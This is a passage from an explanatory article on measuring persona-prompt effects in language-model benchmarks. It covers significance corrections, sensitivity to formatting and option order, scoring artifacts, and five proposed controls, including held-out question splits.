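The correction increases the number of questions each comparison needs. A simpler version, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten phrases, the level drops from 5% to 0.5%, and each comparison needs about 1.7 times as many questions, or roughly 1,500 to detect a difference of 3 points. The correction limits false positives but does not reduce the selection effect, which inflates the winning phrase's score.

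Many published rankings would fail these checks. Chandrahas reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after Holm's correction. The largest of the three was 1.3 points, on 14,042 questions. He had only the total scores, so he couldn't run paired tests, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

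### Changes that should not matter

A statistically significant difference between two prompts might not be due to the persona, because any edit to a prompt can change the score, even one that keeps the meaning the same.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style in few-shot prompts. They tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks, with models such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points in a larger search.

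*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 24 on Qwen2.5-7B and 29 on Gemma 2 9B. On GPT-4o the gap was 46 points, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@" sign, though the average was 69%, so the question mark was an outlier. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples to separate, so this particular choice does not arise there.

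Much of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on a school-science set by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether its full replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. This is more evidence that the large MMLU losses in the California persona study, which also used letter probabilities, partly reflect the scoring.

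A model's average accuracy can stay stable across wordings even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each of six sets under all 12 wordings. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others.

The order of the options has a similar effect. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options that the model had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of their answers, respectively. Accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. In *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), shuffling the four options of medical questions changed accuracy by less than one point on average.

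*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite, a loss of 27 to 45 points for GPT-4o mini on 200 questions per set. The paper attributes the loss to the model's sensitivity to position, but a mistake in updating the answer key after the shuffle would also produce a drop that large.

The table sets these changes beside the persona effects.

| Change | Test | Effect on accuracy |
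|---|---|---|
| Best against worst of 10 formats | 53 tasks, few-shot, models from 2023 | 7.5 points (median) |
| Best against worst of 30 separators | MMLU, few-shot, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 18 to 29 points |
| Shuffled options | Medical questions with four options | Under 1 point on average |
| Five-token expert persona | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | −3.6 points |
| "As a reliability engineer" | Machine failures, four larger Llama models | −0.3 to +0.5 points |
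| Matching the expert to the subject | MMLU, nine open models | About +0.4 points |

The first two rows overstate the contrast because they show the gap between the best and worst of many versions, which is wider than the gap between two versions picked at random. If scores under ten formats follow a bell curve, two random formats differ on average by a little over a third of the range, or about 3 points when the range is 7.5. That is still several times the effect of a matching expert, and close to the loss that the five-token persona caused.

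Adding questions to a test does not remove the error that comes from the wording of the prompt. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in individual answers, against 43% for differences between questions. But the error from questions shrinks as a test gets longer, while the error from wording stays the same if the tester uses one wording throughout. For a model that gets three quarters of the questions right, 0.5% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points in its score. Messing found that the ordinary standard error on MMLU was 57% too small because it left out sources of error like this one.

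### Controls for a persona test

Five controls would separate the effect of a persona from the other explanations:

- **A no-persona prompt.** Everything else, including the answer format, has to be identical. The tester should also check that the software has not inserted a default role.
- **An irrelevant persona of the same length.** If a police officer does as well as a mathematician, expertise is not the cause. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a study of beliefs and not accuracy, shows how to do this. The researchers replaced the facts that set up a persona with equally long neutral facts, for example about Antarctica, and in another control with facts about other characters. The other characters' facts produced some of the effect, but significantly less than the matching ones. One irrelevant prompt is not enough if the tester has tried many personas, because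 *Spurious Prompts* (2026) shows that a deliberate search can find irrelevant prompts that score well. The fair comparison is the best of 20 personas against the best of 20 irrelevant ones.
- **Equal reasoning length.** Both prompts should give the same instruction about reasoning and, on a reasoning model, use the same effort setting. The tester should also report the average length of the replies. If the persona makes them longer, a third prompt should ask for longer reasoning without a role.
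- **Several paraphrases.** Testing five or ten wordings of both the persona and the no-persona prompt shows whether the gap between the two is larger than the gaps within each group. A harmless names-or-colors persona can serve as one more check on this variation.
- **Fresh questions for the chosen phrase.** The tester picks a phrase on one set of questions and reports its score on another.

The International Network calls tuning on the same questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and says absolute numbers matter more. For a persona test on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that split leaves too few for the final comparison. The remaining 200 to 300 questions can detect only a difference of 5 to 6 points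 if exactly one of the two prompts is right on 10% of questions. At that rate, a tester who needs to detect 3 points should first set aside at least 870 questions for the final comparison and tune on the rest.
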